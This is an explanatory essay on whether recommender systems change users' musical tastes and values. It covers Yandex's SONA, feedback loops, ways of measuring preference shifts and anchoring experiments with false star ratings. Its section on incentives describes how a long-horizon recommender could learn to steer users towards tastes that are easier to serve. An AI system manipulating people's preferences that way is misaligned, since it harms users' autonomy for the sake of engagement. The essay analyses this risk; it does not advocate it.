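# How recommender systems shift musical tastes and social values without a bug or an intent to manipulate

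## What does it mean for a recommender to change someone's tastes or values?

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to items and uses those predictions to choose which ones to show and in what order. Recommenders pick the next song on a streaming service, the posts at the top of a social media feed and the products on a shop's front page. Companies use them because their catalogues hold far more than anyone could look through. Most recommenders rely on patterns across many people, a method called collaborative filtering. If a listener has never heard a song that people with similar histories kept playing, that song is a reasonable guess for the listener.

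These systems mostly predict engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as plays, clicks, likes and watch time. Music is a good example because songs are short, responses are simple, and engineers at streaming companies have published a fair amount about their systems. Similar methods rank news and political posts, where they might change a person's values. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines values as whatever a person or group considers important in life.

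### One song, from request to retraining

When someone asks a smart speaker for music without naming an artist, genre or mood, Yandex Music, a subscription streaming service, plays a personal stream called My Vibe. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes SONA, a model that the company's engineers tested on My Vibe's live traffic.

The model starts from the listener's history of up to 8,192 past events, in order. Each event records the track, the artist, the track's length, whether it played on a smart speaker, whether the listener liked it, and how much of the track they heard. If someone stops a 200-second song after 50 seconds, the event records a completion ratio of 0.25 but not the reason they stopped.

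The recommender next selects candidate tracks to rank. *Gryphon* (Tikhonovich, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) describes Yandex's older system, in which more than 15 programs proposed a total of 10,000 tracks per request, a quick filter cut these to 3,000, and a final model ranked the rest. SONA does all of this with one model. It generates short codes for tracks likely to come next, looks up the songs with each code, and scores them.

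The score predicts the listener's response. Yandex's engineers first ranked the possible responses from best to worst as like, play, skip and dislike. They then trained a large model on pairs of recommendations that the same listener had received close together, teaching it to give the higher score to the one with the better response. Other parts of that model each predict one kind of feedback. SONA learns to copy all of these scores, and a fixed weighted formula combines them into one number per song, which sets the order.

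Social media feeds use similar formulas with different inputs, and someone has to choose how much weight each input gets. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper on recommendation and authenticity, reproduces a simplified example by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. In that formula, a predicted comment counts three times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted share counts ten times as much as a like. The formula also subtracts points for probable clickbait, low-quality news and fake accounts.

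When a song plays on the speaker, the listener may be cooking. They let it run, skip it, or occasionally say that they like it. Which plays count as listens is a matter of convention. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025), a study of repeated listening, uses a threshold of 30 seconds, which the industry also uses to decide payments.

Yandex's software groups the events into 15-minute sessions, turns them into training examples and updates the model. A new version goes live every 10 minutes. The median delay between an event and the release of a model trained on it is 45 minutes, so a skip at breakfast can slightly change the model for all its users by mid-morning. This is the feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour trains the model that makes the next recommendations.

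The engineers evaluated SONA in a seven-day experiment with 15% of users in each arm. Compared with the existing system, SONA increased likes by 11.42%, listening time by 6.30%, and the number of active users, which the engineers treated as the main measure, by 4.53%. The other two measures they reported, commands to repeat a song and the number of deeply engaged users, also concern behaviour. They counted the result as a success without reporting any measure of whether users' tastes had changed.

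A recommender's policy is the rule by which it turns what it knows about a user into the next recommendation. Policies differ in how far ahead they optimise. A myopic recommender optimises only for the response to the present recommendation. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes one that chooses the mix of music and podcasts on Spotify's Home page. It earns a reward of 1 if the user streams anything shown and 0 otherwise. Most recommenders in use were myopic when Stray and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022. A long-horizon recommender optimises for total engagement over many future steps, usually by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise a reward added up over time. SONA uses no long-horizon recommenders so far, but *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes work by some Spotify engineers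 on recommendations that build listening habits over months.

### Shown, chosen, liked

An analyst could use a complete log of all this to find out what the listener heard and skipped, but not what the listener likes. People often confuse listening behavior with taste, partly because they use the word "preference" for both.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, keep them apart with separate symbols. At each step the policy shows the user a slate *s*, which is a list of items. The user picks an item *x*. The user also has preferences *u*, a list of numbers which, multiplied with the features of an item, gives the value *u·x* that the user gets from it. In their simulations the link between the three is

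P(choose *x*) ∝ (share of *x* in the slate) × e^(β *u·x*)

where β sets how closely choices follow preferences. Take a listener who is exactly as fond of jazz as of folk. With a slate that is half jazz, they play jazz half the time. With a slate that is nine-tenths jazz, they play it 90% of the time, and *u* has not moved at all. Someone looking only at play counts would think they had found a jazz convert. The opposite error is possible too: a listener can grow tired of a genre and go on playing it because the service offers little else.

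Nobody observes *u* in a real person, so Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users. The problem is worse on a smart speaker than the formula suggests, because the listener sees no list to choose from and "choosing" a song mostly means not objecting to it.

There are two usual ways to measure preferences indirectly. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from the person's behaviour. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that both have faults. People misreport what they like, and the wording of a question can sway them. Behaviour also depends on which options a person had.

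Companies now mostly infer what users like from their behaviour. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), those that once relied on users' ratings have largely stopped because ratings were worse at predicting what users would do. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict behaviour, but it isn't evidence that ratings are a worse guide to what users like.

Behaviour is an ambiguous sign of what someone values. Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping on another for twelve seconds. He might enjoy such videos and want more, or he might have found this one eye-catching but think such things a waste of time. He might have hated it, or not been watching at all because his spouse had started talking to him. The recorded signal is the same in every case. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, give similar examples,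 such as people replying to posts because they are angry or watching addictive videos out of temptation, but they still treat engagement as some evidence of value, and an explicit like as better evidence than a click.

The milder conclusion seems right, at least for music. An observer learns very little from someone watching twelve seconds of a video, but a good deal from their returning to an album for ten years. Even so, no amount of repetition shows whether people approve of their own choices. Brown, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen's argument that actions alone do not reveal preferences, gives the example of a smoker. Someone watching the smoker light up cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack. Ashton and Franklin call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. An everyday example is the wish not to like a guilty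 pleasure. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) uses a related term, "considered preferences", for the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control.

Users can tell a recommender some of what they want. Spotify lets listeners mark a recommendation as not interesting, pick genres for a weekly playlist, or exclude a playlist from their "taste profile", the company's name for what it infers from their searching, listening, skipping and saving. But Stray and colleagues note that most people never use such controls, so recommendations depend mostly on inferences from behaviour.

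### When a taste moves

A preference shift is a change in what a person likes or values (*u* in the notation above), rather than in what they are shown or choose. People's tastes drift anyway as they age, make friends and get bored, so a shift counts as the recommender's effect only if it differs from a baseline, which is how the person's tastes would have changed without the recommender or under a different one.

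There is nothing wrong with a preference shift as such. A friend who lends someone a record may change what they listen to for life. Music teachers try to change tastes, and radio stations did it for decades with the same playlist for everybody. Brown opens his paper with this point: people choose restaurants, careers and partners partly on others' recommendations, and those choices help make them who they are. He thinks that recommenders can play a similar part. One of his examples is the BBC journalist Ellie House, who came to realise that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian and bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". (A friend, he adds, can explain a recommendation. A feed usually leaves people guessing, and they may guess wrong.)

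Some systems are useful only if they change people, and it would be strange to want a recommender that kept everyone's tastes fixed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions software that orders maths exercises so that students learn faster. Spotify staff say their personalisation is partly about pushing listeners a little outside their comfort zone.

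In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), the unwelcome shifts are large or rapid changes driven mainly by the system, especially those that leave the person worse off. Ashton and Franklin instead ask whether the person wanted to change. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out, so a recommender that changed his taste would be helping him. The two tests can give different results. Someone who asks a service to teach them opera might welcome a large, quick shift, and even a slow drift towards music they think worthless could be unwelcome.

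A person's own view is the better guide to whether a recommender moves them away from what they want, but Ashton and Franklin admit that this guide can fail, because a recommender might also change what a person wants to want. Someone asked only afterwards could then sincerely approve of a change they would have refused beforehand, which is a reason to ask both before and after.

### Neither a bug nor an intention

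A recommender can shift people's tastes or values even when its code has no bugs and nobody means to change anyone. If Yandex's software recorded skips as likes, listeners would get more of the songs they had rejected, but that would be a bug, and engineers would presumably find and fix it. Without any such bug or intent, the shifts can arise in two ways.

A side effect is a change that nothing in the system optimises for. For example, a myopic recommender, which optimises only for the response to the next song, might often play a certain kind of slow electronic music because people rarely skip it. Some listeners might grow fond of the music because they hear it so often, even though that fondness played no part in the choice of any song. A myopic recommender can therefore still change tastes. Carroll and colleagues argue that any policy will influence preferences somewhat, and they cite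 earlier studies in which myopic systems also moved users in systematically undesirable directions.

An incentive is different, because here the change pays. In the definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues use, a system has an incentive for some behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. Imagine that engineers reward a recommender for a listener's total plays over the coming year. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because the catalogue holds more songs that fit them. Recommendations that nudge the listener towards an easy taste will then earn more plays later on, and a learner could discover this by trial and error although no engineer had ever thought of it. It might also fail to. The same authors stress that a system may never act on an incentive, for example because it had too little data or too little training. (A change in an algorithm's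 incoming data that its own outputs caused has a name, auto-induced distributional shift, whether or not the change pays.)

A change in taste that starts as a side effect can come to be selected for, because companies keep the models that win their experiments. If a myopic model wins because it has shifted listeners towards tastes that are easier to serve, the company will keep it without knowing why it won. Carroll, Chan and colleagues raise this possibility for the whole process of retraining and tuning.

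Deliberate manipulation by a recommender's owner is a separate matter. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) considers people who would try to shift users' opinions for money, politics or ego. Milder commercial steering is already routine. Under Spotify's Discovery Mode, an artist or label marks a song as a priority, and Spotify becomes more likely to recommend it and takes a commission on the resulting streams in certain parts of the service. Spotify clearly intends the extra exposure, but it doesn't mention any aim of changing what people like when it describes the scheme. Someone decides to run propaganda or paid promotion and can be asked to stop, but nobody decides on the shifts caused by side effects and incentives, which are the subject from here on. Carroll, Chan and colleagues still hold designers responsible for what their systems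 do.

That leaves two claims to test. The first is that recommendations make people's tastes or values different from what they would have been with another recommender or none. The second is that recommendations sometimes move people away from what they want.

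## How do researchers tell a changed preference from changed behaviour?

Suppose a streaming service gives some of its listeners a new recommender, and over the next few months jazz rises from 20% to 35% of what they play. The recommender may have given them a taste for jazz, but it may also have simply played them more of it, or they might have moved towards jazz anyway. The rise of 15 percentage points therefore doesn't measure how much the recommender changed their preferences.

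A fairly simple remedy for the last of these problems is a control group of similar listeners who do not get the new recommender. In an invented example, if jazz rises from 20% to 30% of the control group's plays over the same months, then 10 points of the 15-point rise among listeners with the new recommender would probably have happened anyway, leaving 5 points as the recommender's effect.

Listening changes a good deal for reasons unrelated to recommenders. Kim, Askin and Evans (2023), in *Disrupted Routines Anticipate Musical Exploration*, followed almost 45,000 users of the streaming service Deezer in nine countries from 2018 to 2020. People strayed further from their usual music in months when they travelled, and drifted towards the music of the places they visited. They also strayed during the winter holidays, when they played holiday music, and in 2020 both when governments imposed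 lockdowns and when they lifted them. To estimate the effect of a lockdown, the researchers took the change among listeners in South Africa, which locked down strictly in late March 2020, and, as in the jazz example, subtracted the change among a comparison group, here listeners in Australia, where restrictions were much milder. If a company had launched a recommender in South Africa that month and only compared listening before and after, it would have attributed the pandemic's effects to the recommender.

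A control group doesn't solve the other two problems, because the 5 points are still a difference in plays. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, notes that economics has long had a version of this difficulty. If someone watches a thriller one week and another the next, the first may have given them a taste for thrillers, or they may have liked thrillers all along.

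The choice formula in the previous section implies that if two groups choose from the same slate, the slate cannot explain a difference between their choices. A researcher could end the jazz experiment by switching the recommender off, offering everyone the same list of songs, and counting who picks jazz. If the group that had the recommender still picks more jazz, their taste has probably changed. This test assumes that choices follow preferences roughly as the formula describes. Carroll and colleagues had to make the same assumption, and they tested how badly their estimates suffered when it was wrong.

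### What to measure

The most direct method is to ask people. A listener might rate a song from one to five stars before and after a period of recommendations. Ratings are quick to collect, but participants lose nothing by rating inaccurately, and they may adjust their answers to fit what they think the researcher expects. Economists often prefer to measure willingness to pay, the most that someone would pay for the song. In a common procedure, the participant names a maximum price, the experimenter draws a price at random, and the participant buys the song at the drawn price if that price is no higher than the maximum. Participants do best to name their true maximum, because overstating it risks paying more than the song is worth to them and understating it risks missing a bargain.

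For political and social values, researchers mostly use attitude surveys, and the timing of the questions matters. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed how often users of X saw hostile partisan posts. They put short questions about feelings into the feed during the ten-day experiment, then surveyed people again off the platform the day after it ended. An answer given in the feed may reflect a mood caused by the last post. The later answers are better evidence of a changed attitude, although one day is still a short interval.

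Following an account on a social network is better evidence of a preference than a play or a click, because it is deliberate and usually lasts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 of their participants followed. But people can only follow accounts they have come across, so follows, like plays and clicks, reflect exposure as well as taste.

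Studies of music rely heavily on consumption diversity, which is how varied a person's listening is over a period. One common formula is Shannon entropy. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) applies it to clusters of tracks:

diversity = −Σ *p*ᶜ log *p*ᶜ

where *p*ᶜ is the share of the listener's known tracks that fall in cluster *c*. The result is zero if all the tracks are in one cluster and highest if they are spread evenly. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, object that formulas of this kind ignore how alike the items are. If the items are single songs, a person who alternates between two Beatles songs gets the same score as one who alternates between funk and Gregorian chant.

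How diverse someone's listening appears also depends on which kind of diversity researchers measure. *Follow the guides* (2021) compares people's streaming histories with the programmes of French radio stations over the same period. The stations generally repeated songs more than the listeners did, but they often played more songs by less popular artists.

A diversity score such as entropy also doesn't measure which genres someone plays. If a listener switches from an even mix of jazz and folk to an even mix of techno and opera, the score stays the same. *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity* (2019) therefore treats changes in how diverse someone's tastes are separately from changes in which genres they play.

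Kim and colleagues measure how far the content of someone's listening has moved by means of taste vectors. They give each song a list of 300 numbers, calculated so that songs which people play close together get similar numbers. A listener's taste vector for a month is the average over the songs they played. If *v* is this month's vector and *m* is the mean of the vectors for the previous six months, the cosine distance between them is

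*d* = 1 − (*v* · *m*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*m*‖)

where *v* · *m* is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*. The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. To see the size of the numbers, take a world with only two genres, jazz and folk, and use their shares of plays as the vector. The listeners with the new recommender go from (0.20, 0.80) to (0.35, 0.65), a distance of about 0.031. The control group goes from (0.20, 0.80) to (0.30, 0.70), a distance of about 0.013.

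The choice of six months is somewhat arbitrary, but Kim and colleagues got similar results when they compared each month with only the one before, or with the listener's whole history. A more serious limitation is that taste vectors, despite their name, record behaviour, because they come from plays.

### Real logs and simulated users

Analysing logs is the cheapest way to study recommenders, and it covers the most people. Anderson and colleagues had the listening histories of more than 100 million Spotify users. Listeners behave naturally because they aren't thinking about a study. Logs are good evidence of what people play, where in the app they found it, and how both change over the years.

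Logs of plays are poor evidence of cause because different causes can produce the same log. Anderson and colleagues found that the music Spotify's algorithms picked for people was less varied than the music the same people picked for themselves. They caution that recommendations might be narrowing people's listening, or that people might turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something new.

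The log also depends partly on what the recommender chose to show. Chaney and colleagues (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, use the term "algorithmic confounding" for the problem that arises when analysts try to learn what users like from data on users who had already been exposed to recommendations. If a service has rarely played someone jazz, their history contains little jazz, and an analyst may conclude that they don't like it.

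Chaney and colleagues studied this problem with simulated users, whose true preferences are known because the programmer sets them. The programmer can also run the same simulation twice with one thing changed. *T-RECS* (2021), which describes a software tool for such work, rebuilds their simulation in this way. In one version, the recommender trains once, after 50 of the 100 steps, and then stays fixed. In the other, it keeps retraining on choices that its own recommendations have influenced. Any difference between the two versions comes from this feedback loop, which no experiment on a live service could isolate as cleanly.

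A simulation cannot show that real people behave like its artificial users, and its results can depend on small decisions. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) reports an attempt to repeat work by Chaney and colleagues. They had found that every recommender they tried made users' behaviour more alike than an ideal recommender, one that knows everyone's true preferences, would. The replicators at first misunderstood which pairs of users to compare, and matched users by their true preferences. Compared this way, users' behaviour was less alike under two standard types of recommender than under the ideal one.

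The choice of baseline matters as much in a simulation as in the real world. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon purchase data to simulate shoppers, and reported that the feedback loop made each shopper's purchases more varied. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), the team added listening data from the music site Last.fm and called such increases illusory. In both papers, a simulated user accepts a recommendation with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses alone. When the team compared users at the end of two simulated years, those with higher adoption rates mostly had more varied consumption, and the difference was large on the Last.fm data. But when the team followed users with the same adoption rate through the two years, their consumption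 became steadily less varied.

The team thinks the second comparison gives the truer picture of what the loop does. But the decline appeared at every adoption rate they simulated, including zero, where users ignore the recommender completely. A decline that happens without recommendations is part of the baseline. It may come from the rule the artificial users follow when they choose alone, which favours popular things and things they have already bought. For the narrower question of what the recommender adds, the right comparison is between adoption rates, just as the control group's 10 points have to be subtracted from the 15 in the jazz example.

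### Audits and laboratory studies

One way to audit what a recommender shows people, usually without the company's help, is to set up automated accounts, which are programs that pose as users. The auditor might give two accounts the same viewing history, then make one follow every recommendation and the other ignore them, and record what each is offered. Because the auditor scripts every click, differences between the accounts' feeds must come from the system. This kind of audit can establish that a recommender pushes certain content at certain users, but it provides no evidence of how a person would respond, because a program has no tastes to change.

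Auditors can avoid part of this problem by working through real people's browsers. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes an audit that was also a small experiment, in which volunteers used Twitter (now X) for a week with the algorithmic timeline and a week with the chronological one. The researchers recorded what news appeared and asked the volunteers about their beliefs and their view of the platform.

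Laboratory studies have the opposite strengths. The experimenter plays someone a song and shows them a random rating, presented as the system's prediction of how much they will like it. Because the rating doesn't depend on the song or the listener, any link between it and what the listener then says must come from the rating's influence on the listener. Experimenters can also randomise the order of a list, so that if people prefer the songs at the top, the reason cannot be that those songs are better.

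This is about the cleanest causal evidence available, and it measures liking directly. But the setting is artificial and the session is short. A participant who has just seen four stars might say four stars to be agreeable, or because they are unsure and take the number as a hint. Either would change their answer without changing their taste. Measuring willingness to pay helps with the first problem, because being agreeable then costs money, but it does little about the second. Asking again some weeks later, without showing the number, would be a stronger test.

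### Randomising the feed

A field experiment randomly assigns users of a real service to different recommenders. With enough users, the groups are alike on average in everything else, including tastes nobody has measured. The service can run the experiment itself. Twitter, for example, kept a random group of nearly 2 million daily users on a chronological feed, and *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021) used them as its control group. Outsiders can also run field experiments by paying people to change a setting or install a browser extension that reorders their feed.

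An experiment's result is always relative to what the control group gets. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a podcast experiment in which both groups of Spotify users received recommendations, so it tested the effect of personalising them rather than the effect of having a recommender. Carroll and colleagues suggest using random recommendations to approximate having no recommender, which is easy in a simulation but would give users of a real music service poor recommendations.

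People also fail to do what an experimenter assigned them to do. Suppose that in the jazz experiment only 85% of the listeners who were offered the new recommender used it. The difference between everyone who was offered it and everyone who was not is still 5 points. This is the intention-to-treat effect, and it includes the 15% who never touched the recommender. If those people were unaffected, the whole difference must come from the other 85%, so the effect on the people who complied is

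5 / 0.85 ≈ 5.9 points

A direct comparison between the 85% who took up the new recommender and the control group would be a mistake, because those people were not selected at random and may have been keener on new music to begin with.

The calculation assumes that nobody in the control group used the recommender. If some did, the divisor is the difference between the two groups' rates of use. With 15% of the control group using it, the divisor would be 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 and the effect on compliers about 7.1 points. Similarly, in the X experiment, some people in both groups didn't always keep to their assigned feed. About 85% of participants said they kept to it always or most of the time, and the researchers observed that 89% did so among those who let a browser extension check.

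A campaign's average effect on everyone assigned to it can differ greatly from its effect on the people it reaches. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a large Chinese short-video platform in which 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of these clips for a random 10% of its users until each had been shown one. Only 18.5% of that group received a clip, against 2.3% of the control group. The campaign backfired. It increased late-night use by 14.75% on average across the whole group assigned to it, whether or not they received a clip (the intention-to-treat effect), and by an estimated 92.85% among people who received a clip because of the campaign.

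### When the recommender has changed and the person has not

Eight weeks after the platform stopped boosting the clips, the treated group's late-night viewing was still 3.6% above the control group's. An effect that persists this long after its cause ends looks like good evidence of a changed preference, and many researchers would interpret it that way.

Luo and colleagues think that it was mostly the recommender that had changed. They split the videos that people played into two factors:

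played = recommended × (played / recommended)

The platform controls the first factor, what it recommends, and the second is the share of recommended videos that users went on to watch. After the campaign, the platform recommended more games, anime and sport to the treated group, and less music and news. The categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos had already been watching. The share watched also rose in nearly every category, but the increases did not follow that pattern. If the clips had acted as advertisements and given people a taste for celebrities, the share watched should have risen mainly in categories close to celebrity content. The researchers conclude that the clips prompted reactions from which the recommender learned what these users already liked.

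The argument is good but not conclusive. Luo and colleagues believe the share watched was higher because the recommender was picking better videos within each category, but they say they cannot fully exclude that people had become more willing to watch whatever came up. They had no survey to settle it. Still, the case shows that a difference in behaviour that persists after an experiment may not reflect a changed preference. The recommender retains what it learned during the experiment, so the two groups go on seeing different things. Only a test with identical options or a direct question can show whether people's preferences changed or just their recommendations.

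### Threats to a good experiment

Random assignment makes groups comparable only at the start. If the new recommender annoys people who dislike jazz and they cancel their subscriptions, jazz's share of listening among those who remain will rise even though nobody's taste has changed. This is a real concern in music, because Anderson and colleagues found that listeners with narrow tastes were more likely to leave Spotify than listeners with broad ones. Their own comparison over time includes only people who were active at both the start and the end. In the X experiment, 4,965 of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey also completed the last, and those who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out. Gauthier and colleagues used a method called Lee bounds to estimate how far selective dropout could have moved the result. It removes the highest or the lowest scorers from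 whichever group kept more of its members. They concluded that selective dropout had not mattered much.

Most experiments are also short compared with the time people take to acquire tastes. Ten days and seven weeks are typical lengths for those described here. A short study can miss a slow change or exaggerate a passing one. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the effect on total use of the app was about 2% in the first week, roughly half that for the next six weeks, and undetectable afterwards.

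A harder problem is that the recommender may already have influenced participants before an experiment begins. Three-quarters of the participants in the X experiment were already using the algorithmic feed when it began. Taking them off it measures the effect of stopping, which may be quite different from the effect of never having started, because they keep the accounts they followed while using it. The researchers therefore also switched the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed. This is closer to what most people want to know, but those users had deliberately avoided the algorithm and may not react as others would. In the jazz example, ten years of earlier recommendations could have influenced even the 20% at the start, and no control group drawn from the same service would reveal that influence.

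Finally, treating one group can also affect the other. If both groups share a recommender that trains on everybody's behaviour, the treated listeners' new fondness for jazz will bring a little more jazz to the control group, and the measured difference will be too small. Luo and colleagues expect their own estimates to be too small for this reason, though probably not by much, since only a tenth of users were treated. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a related problem for companies that test a new model on a small group. The old model still produces most of the training data and shapes both the popularity of items and the incentives of the people who make them, so the test may poorly predict what will happen when everybody gets the new model.

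Comparing individuals cannot reveal some changes, such as a public splitting into audiences that share no sources. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to study such changes by combining logs with simulation. Their model has separate settings for what users see and how they respond, and they fitted it to five years of retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets. It described every month except March 2020 better than simply repeating the month before. In the model, putting everyone on a chronological feed made the outlets' audiences overlap more, which a trial on a few thousand scattered users could not have detected. But the model covers only retweets, and two people who retweet the same newspaper may still disagree about what it says.

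## Can a recommendation change how much someone likes a song?

Some recommenders show how much they predict the user will like each item, often as a number of stars. Gediminas Adomavicius, Jesse Bockstedt, Shawn Curley and Jingjing Zhang, who teach at American business schools, have together done much of the laboratory work on whether altering that number changes people's opinion of the item. They started with television programmes and jokes and went on to songs.

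### False predictions

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues reported three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). Their earlier workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), describes the work in detail.

They began by having 206 people watch the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rate it from one to five stars. Most participants also saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them. In fact there was no recommender, and the experimenters had assigned people at random to see either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. Some saw the prediction before the episode and some after it. The experimenters told others that the system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. A control group of 29 saw no prediction and gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. The other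 groups' average ratings were:

| When the prediction appeared | 4.5 stars shown | 1.5 stars shown | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, described as tentative | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

The difference of 0.70 stars in the top row is 0.71 standard deviations, a medium to large effect by the usual conventions in psychology. The two predictions people saw were three stars apart, so their ratings moved by about a quarter of a star for each star of difference.

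When the prediction was tentative, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The team concluded that people consider how much they trust a system and don't simply copy its number. That is plausible, but with only about 30 people in each group, the drop from 0.70 to 0.25 could itself be due to chance.

These invented predictions could be further off than a working recommender's usually are, so the team built a real recommender from the ratings that the sitcom's viewers had given to other programmes. For each of 197 new participants, it picked a show they had not seen and predicted they would rate between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. The experimenters then showed each participant the true prediction, a prediction 1.5 stars higher, one 1.5 stars lower, or no prediction. On average, people who saw a raised prediction rated the show 0.40 stars above the true prediction, and people who saw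 a lowered one rated it 0.12 stars below. The difference between these two groups was 0.52 stars, or 0.53 standard deviations.

Displaying the true prediction made almost no difference to the average. Those who saw it rated their show 0.13 stars above the prediction, and those who saw nothing rated it 0.14 above. The prediction could still have influenced individual ratings. Even a good recommender predicts too high for some people and too low for others, and if each person's rating moves a little towards the prediction, the shifts cancel out in the average.

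In the last of the three experiments, 61 people rated 50 jokes and then 40 more with predicted ratings beside them. The experimenters had raised or lowered 30 of those predictions by 0.5 to 1.5 stars. People's ratings moved in the same direction by 0.35 stars for each star of alteration, and the relation was close to linear. The correlation between the alterations and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but varied widely, from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few people did not follow the predictions at all.

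The team's later review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), gives the general size of the effect for films, television, songs and jokes as 0.35 stars per star. That matches the joke experiment, but the television experiments work out to only 0.23 and 0.17.

### Paying for songs

The team next asked people to price songs instead of rating them. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments in which people could buy digital songs. *How Digital Recommendation Engines Shape Consumer Preferences* (Low, 2018) reproduces the team's summary of them for managers. Across the experiments, 169 college students rated songs so that an algorithm could learn their tastes. They then saw songs they did not own, each with a star rating presented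 as a personal prediction, and said how much they would pay, from 0 to 99 cents.

In one experiment the star ratings were random, and each extra star raised the price people offered for a song by 12% to 17%. In another, the team added random errors of up to 1.5 stars in either direction to an algorithm's real predictions. Each star of added error changed the price by 10% to 13%, so errors in real predictions had nearly as much influence as random ratings. This matters because every real recommender makes errors, and the algorithm the team used was off by about 0.78 stars on a typical song.

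Participants in these two experiments could play a 30-second sample of each song but did not have to. Some may have used the stars as a substitute for listening, which would be quite reasonable. In the remaining experiment, they had to listen to every sample before naming a price, and the ratings were again random. Each extra star still added 8% to 12%. (The 2022 review puts the effect on prices at almost 20%, which is higher than any of these figures.)

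Besides randomising the ratings, the team controlled for taste directly, with an equation of roughly this form:

price = *a* + *b* × (stars shown) + *c* × (stars the algorithm really predicted)

Here *b* measures the effect of the displayed rating, and *c* measures the effect of the listener's own taste, as the algorithm estimated it from their earlier ratings. According to the online appendix to *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, *b* was about 3.6 cents and *c* about 6.3 when the displayed ratings were random and listening was optional. When listening was compulsory, *b* fell to about 2.0 cents and *c* was about 8.5. Listeners' own taste therefore had roughly two to four times as much effect as the false rating. The true ratio is probably higher, because the algorithm's estimates of taste were imprecise, which makes taste look less important than it is.

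### Why a number sways people

Psychologists call this kind of influence anchoring. When people estimate a number, they tend to stay too close to one they have just seen. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had seen a high number guessed higher, although they knew the wheel had nothing to do with Africa.

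One explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach the first answer that seems plausible. Someone who thinks a film they saw last year deserves between three and four stars will stop near three if the anchor is low and near four if it is high. Adomavicius and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the effect, because their participants had only just watched the show or heard the song and should have been fairly sure how much they liked it. This objection seems too quick, because a person may remember a sitcom perfectly well and still have no idea whether to give it three stars or three and a half.

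A high prediction might also put people in a favourable frame of mind, so that they notice the good jokes and forgive the bad ones. If so, a prediction shown before the episode should have more influence than one shown after it. The sitcom experiment found no reliable difference between the two. The team concluded that the prediction probably influences people while they are deciding on their answer.

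*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) tested seven ways of displaying predictions. Graphical displays influenced people less than numerical ones, but no design eliminated the influence. It was stronger when the prediction and the person's answer used the same format. The formats don't have to match, though, since star ratings also shifted prices given in cents.

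The most relevant finding for music streaming, reported in a review by Adomavicius and colleagues, is that seeing a list of top recommendations without predicted ratings had no detectable effect on people's later judgements. People who saw such a list with predicted ratings showed the usual effect. A smart speaker that plays the next song doesn't show the listener a rating, so if such a service changes how much people like songs, it probably does so in some other way.

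### A changed answer or a changed taste?

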